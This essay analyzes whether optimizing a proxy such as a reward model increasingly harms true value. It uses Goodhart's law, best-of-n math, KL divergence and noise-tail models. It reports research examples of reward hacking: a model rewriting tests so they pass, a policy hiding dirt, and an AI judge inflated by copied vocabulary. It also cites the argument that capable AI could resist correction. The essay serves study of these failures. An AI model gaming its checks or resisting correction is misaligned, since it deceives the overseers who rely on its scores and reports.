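# Whether the Gap Between a Proxy and Its Goal Grows as Optimization Gets Stronger

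## What it means for a proxy to diverge from its goal

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. For example, schools use test scores to judge whether pupils are learning, and someone who wants to be healthy may count steps. The philosopher Neth gives both examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, along with GDP as a proxy for welfare and citation counts as a proxy for good research.

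In the school example, the goal is that pupils understand mathematics, and the proxy is their average mark on a yearly exam. Optimization is whatever the school does to raise that mark, such as hiring better teachers or drilling pupils on past papers. Optimization strength is how hard the school tries to raise it. One crude measure would be the hours of exam practice per week. AI researchers use other measures, such as the number of answers a system drafts before it keeps the highest-scoring one. The true value is how much mathematics the pupils actually understand, which an examiner could find out by questioning each of them at length, though this would be expensive.

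Trying to raise the mark usually helps at first, since most ways of raising it involve teaching some mathematics. Any trouble comes later. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

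### The claim about AI

Engineers also train AI systems on proxies, such as a score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from a set of tests that a program has to pass. Either score covers only part of what the developers want. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) wrote that Goodhart effects matter more when more power goes into optimizing the proxy. They thought the problem was especially serious for AI because it supplies more of that power.

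Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Goodhart's Curse* that an agent searching for the highest value of a proxy is also unintentionally searching for places where the proxy overstates the goal, because those places score well. A more powerful agent searches a larger space and so finds smaller loopholes. On this account, the problem gets worse as agents become more powerful, and a proxy's good record under weak optimizers is poor evidence of how it will perform under strong ones.

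One argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depends heavily on that idea. According to this argument, developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train on proxies, and their systems keep getting better at optimizing. Because the gap between proxy and goal grows with optimization strength, proxies that work now will fail later, at a point nobody can predict, and by then the systems will be capable enough to resist correction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) defends nearly the same argument and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Neth adds that scale also matters, because a failing proxy does more damage in a system used worldwide than in one person's decisions.

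Shorter versions of the claim are common. *What failure looks like* forecasts that machine learning will widen the gap between easy goals and hard ones, such as the gap between persuading people and helping them work out what is true. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain why reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) gets worse as models get smarter. But writers who agree that a proxy and its goal "diverge" under optimization pressure often mean quite different things.

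### A wider gap, a weaker correlation, a lower true value

In the plainest sense, a proxy diverges from its goal when the gap between them widens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the gap as the proxy score minus the true value, once both are on a common scale. The invented figures below are for two schools that raise their exam marks at the same rate.

| Exam practice (hours a week) | Exam mark, both schools | True value, School A | Gap, School A | True value, School B | Gap, School B |
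|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 57 | 3 |
| 4 | 70 | 63 | 7 | 60 | 10 |
| 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| 8 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 45 | 45 |

At School A, the gap between exam marks and learning grows with every extra hour of practice, but the pupils also learn more. The marks overstate their learning by a growing amount, which alone is no reason for the school to stop the practice. A growing gap means that the proxy exaggerates progress, but real progress may or may not be happening.

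The gap can also exist without doing anything. If a lenient examiner gives every pupil ten extra marks, the gap is ten and the ranking of pupils stays exactly as it was. Wahi makes the general point: a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant cannot cause a systematic decline, however hard anyone selects on it. Wahi also warns that the size of the gap depends on the units and offset of the proxy, so gaps from unrelated tests are not comparable without calibration, and a study should report both scores separately. (Wang and colleagues define the gap with the opposite sign, true value minus proxy, which is worth knowing before comparing papers.)

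Divergence can also mean that the correlation between proxy and goal weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect this way, as optimization causing the statistical relationship between the two to collapse. Suppose a university admits every applicant above some exam mark and keeps raising the bar. The mark is a good guide to understanding among all applicants, but those who scored 97 or more differ by only a mark or two, and much of that difference is luck on the day. The correlation within the admitted group drops, even though the group may be the best the university has ever had.

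In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that the correlation between a proxy and its goal can go to zero while the expected value of the goal rises without limit. They assume that the goal and the proxy's error are both normally distributed, with the goal varying more than the error, and consider only options above a proxy threshold that keeps rising. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and the error, independent of it, has a variance of 1, then far out in the tail the true value is about four fifths of the proxy score, with both measured from their averages. The gap between them therefore also grows without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart.

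The sense of divergence that should worry people is a fall in true value, which can be measured from the peak or from the starting point. School B does best at four hours of practice. This is its turning point, the optimization strength beyond which true value drops while the proxy still rises. Going past it is overoptimization. At six hours, the pupils know less than they did at four but more than they did with no practice. Only at eight hours do they know less than they did with no practice.

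Neth uses a small model to separate the two comparisons. True value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and limited resources force a tradeoff between them. The proxy measures only happiness. Fully optimizing it always produces a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty, for a true value of about 4.25, while the best achievable is about 6.6. Neth calls the shortfall from the best the ideal proxy loss and the shortfall from the status quo the actual proxy loss. A world that starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6, ends up worse off, while one that starts with 2 of each gains about a quarter of a point. Whether optimization does harm therefore depends on the starting point, since the final state is the same in both cases.

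### Noise and range

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which proxies fail into four types, and two of them need nothing more than selection on a score. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, so the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score. In extremal Goodhart, optimization carries the system outside the range in which the proxy was a good guide, and there the old relationship no longer holds. (The other two involve interventions that change the causes behind the proxy, and other agents who game it.)

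Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but it is mild in the simplest case. Yudkowsky acknowledges that when the proxy and the true value are positively correlated bell-curve variables, picking the option with the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value. He also says that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies.

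But the mild result depends on the noise being about the same size everywhere. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are off by about $2, and five are worth minus $20 each, with estimates that are off by about $100. Taking the highest estimate picks a bad action about nine times in ten and averages about minus $17, while choosing at random would average minus $5. With only one action of each type, taking the highest estimate averages about minus $1.50, which is better than choosing at random. So a wider search can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one through noise alone, provided the worst options also have the noisiest estimates.

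Extremal Goodhart is the more worrying type for forecasting. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. A relationship between measured wind speed and damage that held on ordinary days would then mislead in a hurricane. Similarly, exam marks track understanding among pupils who study in the ordinary way, but a pupil who has memorized the answers to every past paper is far outside that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that weak optimization may show no sign of the breakdown. The two invented schools have identical figures up to two hours of practice, so a headteacher who had seen only those rows could not tell which school was which.

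### Possible shapes of the curve

Plot the proxy score and the true value against optimization strength, and several pictures are possible:

- Steady growth. The gap keeps widening and true value keeps rising more slowly than the proxy, as in the bell-curve case.
- Saturation. Something levels off. If it is the gap, the proxy overstates by a fixed amount and remains a good guide. If it is the true value, further optimization is wasted effort.
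- Rise then fall. True value climbs to a turning point and then declines while the proxy goes on rising, as at School B.
- Bounded loss. True value falls, but only to some floor, because the things the proxy ignores cannot drop below a minimum. In Neth's model beauty stops at zero.

These patterns can combine, as when a rise and fall ends at a floor. The list is also incomplete, since Wahi mentions immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

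In recent work on AI systems, the curve of true performance against optimization can take more than one shape. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that past a certain amount of optimization against a learned proxy, performance "can plateau or degrade". *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that draw several answers from a language model and use a score to choose among them. It proves that expected true value has at most one peak, and in its experiments that value rose and then collapsed as the number of answers grew. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that a decline does not always happen and is less common when proxy and goal are close, but becomes more likely as optimization pressure increases.

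### What catastrophe requires

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which overoptimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Only harm matters to the argument for catastrophe, and most harm is too small, because a catastrophe requires true value to fall far below where it started. A school at six hours of practice, for example, has overoptimized but is still better off than when it started.

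Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define catastrophe relative to a baseline, which is the best result obtainable without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. They interpret this baseline as the value of the designer's position before anyone deploys an AI. Performance is catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold that can be no higher than the baseline. For an AI agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, the baseline is the grid as people run it today. An agent that does nothing preserves it, and an agent that acts at random would be very unlikely to get a change accepted, so in their account the danger comes from competence. They also say that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

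*Catastrophic Goodhart* uses "catastrophic" for a milder outcome, in which a system earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the model it started from. The optimization is entirely wasted, but nobody ends up worse off than before. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that unlimited loss cannot occur under its assumptions, which make the error independent of the goal. A theorem about "catastrophic" Goodhart may therefore not apply to catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense.

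An agent can know that its proxy is imperfect and still have no reason to hold back from maximizing it. *All I know is Goodhart* describes an agent that knows only that its proxy differs from the goal and that errors in either direction are equally likely. The errors cancel in expectation, so the agent's best policy is still to maximize the proxy. Holding back is justified only if the agent also knows that the errors get worse in the places where hard optimization leads.

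Maier and colleagues try to supply this. They rely on proofs that the outcome depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. They argue that for general-purpose AI extreme errors are probably more common, because human preferences leave the error so many unconstrained directions in which to grow. That is a reason to expect some bad directions, but a much weaker reason to expect a particular distribution of errors, and the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. Maier and colleagues also hold that nobody can determine in advance which case applies. If so, this uncertainty justifies caution, but not a confident prediction that true value will fall, let alone by how much.

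## How optimization strength and true value are measured

Neither optimization strength nor true value is straightforward to measure in an AI system. Strength has no obvious unit like the hours a student spends practicing for an exam, so most studies measure how far optimization has moved the model from where it started. People don't have time to check every answer the model writes, so studies often measure true value using the score of a second, larger model in place of a human judge.

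### KL divergence and best-of-n

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy, the model being optimized, differs from its starting version. Researchers calculate it by taking the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each of the optimized policy's answers has become, then averaging over those answers. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. The unit is the nat, and an answer that has become about 2.7 times likelier contributes one nat.

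A post by OpenAI on measuring Goodhart's law gives the KL divergence for the case where someone keeps drawing answers until one falls in a chosen set. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in that set. If the set is the best quarter of answers, the KL divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

Best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, does roughly this. The best of four draws tends to come from the top quarter, but not always, so the KL divergence is a little lower:

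KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Each possible answer has a rank by proxy score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The chance that all n draws fall below rank u is u^n, so the rank of the highest-scoring draw has density n·u^(n−1). This density is also how many times likelier an answer of that rank is to be the winner than to come up in a single draw. Its average logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the winner's average log u, which is −1/n, giving log n − (n − 1)/n.

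| Answers drawn (n) | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about four nats, so best-of-n is a poor way to apply a lot of optimization. It is convenient for experiments, though, because someone who has scored 60,000 answers can also work out the expected result for every smaller n by averaging over all subsets of that size.

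Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. In their example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. Selection can at most make the model always answer 1, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many answers one draws. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. The error is small when repeated answers are unlikely, which should hold for long pieces of text but not for multiple-choice questions.

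### Other measures of strength

Exponential tilting is a version of the same idea used in theoretical work. It multiplies the starting probability of every answer by e raised to λ times its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The parameter λ sets the optimization strength. If one answer scores a point higher than another, a λ of 2 multiplies its probability relative to the other by 7.4. No other policy at the same KL divergence from the starting policy has a higher expected proxy score.

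Nobody can sample from the tilted policy exactly because, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains, picking each next word would mean summing over every possible way of finishing the text. Aouad and colleagues approximated the policy by drawing 8,192 answers to each prompt and reweighting them. A pool of that size caps the KL divergence at log 8,192, about 9 nats, because the most extreme tilt puts all the weight on a single answer.

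Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The number of training steps is the easiest measure to record, but it means little unless the step size is also known. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of three sizes to write summaries, using a reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score another model's outputs). When the learning rate, which sets the step size, was one in a million, all three quickly overoptimized. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest trained stably, but the middle one did not.

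Researchers can also measure optimization strength by how weak the regularization is. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, or a bonus for keeping outputs varied, and weakening either allows stronger optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* converts the size of such a bonus, α, into an "optimisation pressure" of e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. This works in small simulated environments, where an algorithm can solve for the best policy for each value of α.

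In language models, the setting may not control much. Çağatan and Akgün found that their models overoptimized at the higher learning rate whatever the size of the bonus, and that at the lower rate the smallest model did about as well with no bonus as with one. They ran each setting only once, so some of this may be chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early. True value depended on the KL divergence the policy reached, and the penalty only determined where it stopped. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

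Finally, one can measure optimization strength by the proxy score itself, since that is the quantity being optimized. This stops working once the score reaches a ceiling, as when a program already passes all its tests.

### Why KL divergence cannot rank different methods

KL divergence can be measured for any method, but the same amount can have different effects depending on the method, which limits its use for comparing them. Gao and colleagues optimized language models against the same kinds of reward model with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, both while true value was rising and after it began to fall.

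They explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its KL divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step begins where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports much higher KL divergence for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

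This makes some natural comparisons misleading. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true value started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats, but the two may not be equally strong optimizers at that point because, as OpenAI cautions in the same post, "not all nats are equal".

One of two reasons Gao and colleagues give for KL divergence being an imperfect measure of optimization strength is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model begins one answer in a hundred with "Certainly", and training makes it do so every time. That adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence even if neither the proxy nor the true value changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a less artificial example. A search for text that a reward model would score highly found a string so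 improbable that producing it one time in a hundred would add about 13 nats, though the average score would rise by less than 0.03.

The other reason is that a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. If one answer in a million has a proxy score of 1,000,000, making that answer a thousand times more common raises the average proxy score by about 1,000 but adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence. The theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart* rely on this mechanism, though the reward models tested there did not seem to have such extreme scores.

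Small changes can also add up over time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied an AI policy that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin. The proxy includes the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less. Each decision looks much like the original policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares how often two policies reach each situation, rather than what they choose there. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but they differ for agents that take many steps, which are the systems that the argument for catastrophe is mostly about.

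KL divergence still limits how much the gap can change when the proxy score and the true value both lie between 0 and 1. Wahi shows that the change is at most 2 × √(KL/2), which is 0.2 at 0.02 nats. At half a nat the limit reaches 1, the largest gap possible, so it gives no information at the 6 to 10 nats that best-of-n experiments reach.

Gao and colleagues also plotted true value against the proxy score, which made best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap and peaked at a higher true value. The proxy score seems the better measure of optimization for comparing methods against one reward model. KL divergence works well enough within a single method, and true value peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies of two different sizes. Since optimization can be measured in more than one way, anyone who claims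 that a stronger optimizer does worse has to say how strength is measured.

### Where true value comes from

Human labels are expensive, and estimating people's preferences accurately takes many of them, especially when the differences are small and the experimenter wants many points along a curve. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models, taking the gold model's score at each stage as the true value.

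That definition leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. Using a gold reward model cannot reveal this failure, because whatever the model scores highly counts as good. If labellers' mistakes matter much in practice, the measured decline in true value is smaller than the real decline.

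The gold model's judgments are also unusually consistent, since they don't vary with fatigue or changes of opinion. Aouad and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding noise, so that about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference. Gao and colleagues worry that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to people. Their gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family than their proxies, which should reduce this similarity somewhat.

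The gold model can also be hacked, which is the most troubling problem for questions about strong optimizers. Laidlaw and colleagues had planned to compare their policies with one trained directly on the true reward, but they left out that comparison for language models because they found that enough optimization pressure could exploit the gold model. This matters less when the optimizer has access only to the small proxy. But the gold score may no longer mean much far from the starting policy, where the argument for catastrophe most depends on it.

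Fresh human labels avoid the artificial definition of true value, but they are expensive, and a persuasive answer can still fool a labeller. Another AI model is a common substitute for human labellers. Çağatan and Akgün, for example, had GPT-4o-mini compare their models' summaries with reference summaries. Such a judge is itself a proxy, and it probably favours some of the same qualities as the reward model.

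Held-out tests, which the optimizer never sees, are the usual choice for code and other work that a computer can check. Wahi distinguishes holding out new inputs from holding out the evaluator. Testing a system on new questions with the same judge can show whether it has memorized cases, but not whether it has learned to exploit that judge's preferences. Using a second judge on the old questions can detect such exploitation but miss memorization. In one system Wahi describes, a prompt change that copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, which the acceptance rate could not have shown. Even a good held-out test covers only the requirements that somebody thought to test, and it gradually becomes less independent if developers keep using its results to choose between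 versions.

Another way to measure true value is to wait for the outcome. A school could find out whether its pupils cope with university mathematics, and a company could check whether an agent's code still works a year later. Faking an outcome is harder than impressing a judge. But outcomes arrive too late to guide the optimization, many other things affect them, and waiting is unacceptable when the outcome could be a catastrophe.

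A few experiments avoid these problems by choosing tasks with an exact answer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model solves an arithmetic puzzle by editing a program, and the proxy is whether the program's test passes. The model can cheat by changing the numbers in the puzzle or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The experimenters can check the arithmetic separately, so they know exactly how often it cheats. This setup is less realistic, because the designers built the loophole and already knew where to look for cheating.

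### The size of the gap depends on the units

Reward models learn from comparisons, so only the differences between their scores matter, and adding a constant to every score is harmless. The size of the gap also depends on the units. Suppose the proxy score and true value both average zero at first, and best-of-n raises them to 2.0 and 0.8, a gap of 1.2. Doubling every proxy score makes the gap 3.2, and multiplying every proxy score by 0.4 makes it zero. In each case best-of-n picks the same answers, and their average true value is still 0.8.

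Reporting how much the gap has grown since the start, as Wahi suggests, removes a constant offset but does not undo the doubling. Correcting that requires putting the two scores on a common scale. Gao and colleagues set the average score of the starting policy to zero for every reward model, gave the gold scores a variance of one, and rescaled each proxy so that its confidence in its comparisons matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

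*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* rescales the proxy and the goal separately so that the worst achievable policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 on each. It then measures how far true value has fallen from its peak by the end of optimization. This drop has no arbitrary units, but computing it requires knowing the best and worst policies, which is realistic only in small environments. The point where true value starts to fall is easier to compare, because rescaling or shifting either score does not move it.

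*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows that the raw gap between proxy score and true value can be misleading. It compares two hand-written policies in a simulated room, one that hides the dirt it stands on and one that carries dirt to the bin. Across 20 random layouts, the hiding policy averaged a proxy score of 24.0 and a true value of 0.0, while the policy that used the bin averaged 23.9 and 3.6. The second policy did what the designers wanted, yet its gap was 20.3, close to the hiding policy's 24.0. The proxy scores were also nearly identical, so the difference between the policies is clear only when proxy score and true value are reported together.

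## Which shapes the curve can take in theory

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is the goal plus random noise. Suppose a language model can write many answers to a question. Each answer has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is noise independent of V. Both V and X are normally distributed with mean zero.

### Normal noise

To work out how much true value to expect from an answer with a given score, let c be Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), the goal's share of the proxy's variance. The covariance between the score and the remainder V − cU is Var(V) − c × (Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. Because the remainder and the score are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. That leaves

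E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the goal and the noise have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of expected true value. An answer that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The gap grows from 1 to 3, but the expected true value grows just as much. With a noisier proxy, each extra point adds less true value, but the expected gain never turns negative.

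Gao and colleagues, who give this formula, point out that true value would always rise with the proxy if noise of this kind were the only problem. In their experiments, true value peaked and then fell, which they attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy outside its usual range.

Normally distributed noise produces strongly diminishing returns. If the goal and the noise are both normal with a variance of 1, the expected true value of the answer with the highest proxy score is about 2.3 out of a thousand answers and only about 3.4 out of a million.

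Aouad and colleagues give a reason why true value could stop rising altogether. In their model, developers learn about answers only by comparing pairs of them. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and developers can expect only average value from the rest. However hard they optimize, they therefore cannot expect to do better than the best answer they compared. If true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and every answer is relevant to the prompt, the expected gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)), which is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

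Below that ceiling, the limit on true value rises with the square root of the KL divergence. It flattens at about 7.6 nats for a thousand comparisons and 14.5 nats for a million. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable proxy and starting policy, true value stays within a constant factor of the limit at every KL divergence, so true value saturates without collapsing. The model assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover how real reward models generalize, sometimes wrongly, from the answers they were trained on.

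### Other kinds of error

The straight-line result assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend it to normal errors X that have a covariance C with the goal V, which changes the slope to (Var(V) + C) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2C). They consider only cases where the goal varies more than the error, and in those the slope is always positive. If the error varies more, the slope can be negative. With a goal variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers the true value by a quarter of a point on average. Optimizing the proxy is then harmful from the start, because it overrates bad answers by so much.

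The result also depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose half of the answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The proxy adds noise from one of three bell-shaped distributions, each with a scale of 1. The Laplace distribution has more extreme values than the normal distribution, and the Cauchy distribution has far more. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer with a particular score is good:

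| Proxy score | Normal noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99% | 73% | 53% |

With normal noise, each extra unit of error lowers the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good answer. With Laplace noise, the factor stays the same, so any score above 1 is equally good evidence. Heavy-tailed noise, such as Cauchy noise, can remove the gain completely. When the error is already large, one more unit barely lowers its probability, so an enormous score is about as likely to come from a bad answer as from a good one.

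*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for true values with an upper and a lower limit. As the number of draws in best-of-n grows, true value approaches the best possible if the noise is normal, levels off if it is Laplace, and returns to its starting average if it is heavy-tailed.

These results describe limits, and it may take an impractical number of draws to get near them. Gui and colleagues simulated noise from Student's t-distribution, which has a parameter that controls how heavy its tails are. When the tails were heavy (a parameter of 2.5 to 6), true value had passed its peak and was falling by 512 draws. At a parameter of 30, where the distribution looks almost normal, true value was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to its starting average. By their formula for the speed of the return, true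 value would need around 10^32 draws to fall back as far as it did with 512 draws in the heaviest-tailed case. Someone who tested this proxy at any feasible number of draws would conclude that it was safe, which would be correct in practice.

Even normally distributed noise can do harm if the worst options have the noisiest scores, as in Yudkowsky's example. Gui and colleagues prove that, as the number of draws grows, the true value of the answer best-of-n selects approaches the level at which scores are noisiest. They tested this with true values spread evenly between about −1.7 and 1.7. In the worst case, the selected answer's true value had fallen 1.9 from its peak by 512 draws and was lower than if answers had been chosen at random. In one of the failing cases, the proxy still ranked answers with 83% accuracy, so good average ranking does not rule out this failure.

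In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the proxy's errors tend to be large when true value is small, and true value falls towards its minimum of zero as the proxy rises. Contrary to the usual rule about tails, it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. So predicting the curve requires knowing which answers the errors affect, as well as how common extreme errors are.

### Best-of-n and its four regimes

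Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the proxy scores, so a single plot of answers' average true value against their proxy rank, from 0 to 1, describes all of these cases. Drawing more answers moves the selected answer towards the right-hand end, since it typically comes from about the top 1/n of the ranking.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* contains a theorem about what this does to expected true value when the true value is bounded. As n grows, true value either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, which gives four regimes:

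- Monotonic improvement, where more draws always help.
- Reward hacking, where true value rises and then falls.
- Reward grokking, where it falls and then rises.
- Immediate decline, where any selection on the proxy does harm.

The theorem has the title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows true value to improve forever, as it does with independent normal noise.

The theorem is also too strong as stated, because a bounded true value can turn more than once. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.99, and is otherwise worth nothing. This could happen if a reward model likes decent answers, likes a certain kind of plausible nonsense even more, and likes the rare excellent answer most of all. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

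0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.99^n

The value is 0.41 for one draw, rises to 0.63 at three draws, falls to 0.29 at 25 and rises again to almost 1 at 1,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a result about sign changes to a function that changes with n.

In the version that Gui and colleagues prove, the best-of-n curve can have no more turning points than the plot of true value against rank. If that plot turns at most once, the four regimes are the only possibilities. If it rises to a single peak and then falls, someone who sees true value start to fall can safely stop increasing n. With other shapes, a fall may be temporary, as in reward grokking. If the plot turns several times, a later recovery may be temporary too.

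They also found that the plot turned with a real reward model. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model scored them. When the reward model was given both the question and the answer, there was no statistically clear decline in the share of correct choices. When it was given only the answer, that share peaked when the choice was among four answers and was 6 percentage points lower when it was among 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers had gone from being correct 5 points more often than average to 3 points less often.

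### A small loophole at the top

Suppose the proxy score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that it equals the true value except in the top fraction e of answers, which are worthless. These might be answers that fool the reward model completely. The winner's rank u again has density n·u^(n−1), and the winner is worth u if u is below 1 − e and nothing otherwise. Integrating u × n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1 − e gives

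expected true value = n/(n+1) × (1 − e)^(n+1)

The factor n/(n+1) is the expected proxy score, which rises with every extra draw. The other factor shrinks, because each draw is another chance to hit the loophole.

| Answers drawn (n) | Proxy score | True value, e = 0.1 | True value, e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
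| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If one answer in ten exploits the loophole, true value peaks at three draws. If one in a hundred does, it peaks at nine and ten draws, which tie. After n draws, another draw stops helping once (n + 1)² is more than 1/e, where e is the share of answers that exploit the loophole, so the peak is at roughly 1/√e draws. Making the loophole a hundred times rarer therefore allows only about ten times as many draws before true value begins to fall.

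The proxy with the smaller loophole looks excellent by ordinary standards, since its correlation with true value is 0.94 across all answers. Testing it with a few draws would reveal little about the loophole. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction e of answers can change the expected true value of best-of-n by at most about n × e of its range, so the flaw has little effect until n gets close to 1/e. For example, a loophole of one answer in ten thousand changes the result of best-of-10 by at most about 0.001 of that range.

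True value ends at zero here only because the example gives the loophole answers a value of zero. If they were worth −10 instead, and still made up one answer in a hundred, true value would peak at two draws, fall below its starting point by the fourth draw, and eventually approach −10. The proxy scores are the same in both versions, so a developer cannot tell from them which version applies.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports a similar test with 60,000 real answers to one prompt. The experimenters set the true value equal to a reward model's score, except among the top-scoring answers, where they made it fall as the score rose. As optimization got stronger, true value rose and then collapsed. When the flaw covered the top 5% of answers, choosing among the drawn answers with probabilities that favoured high scores did about 10% better than always taking the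 highest-scoring one, starting at around 50 draws. Because the experimenters built in the flaw, the result is evidence about the mechanism but not about how common such flaws are.

### Trade-offs between behaviours

An agent that acts over many steps can also lose true value without finding any loophole. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this geometrically.

One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that action in that situation. The agent has limited time and can only act in situations it can reach, so only some combinations of frequencies are possible. These combinations form a polytope, a flat-faced solid that may have many dimensions. The proxy and the goal are two directions in this space, and a policy scores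 higher on either one the farther it lies in that direction.

Suppose optimization starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90 degrees, true value rises too. Eventually the path hits a face, where some frequency has reached its limit. It must then turn along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest, and true value may fall there.

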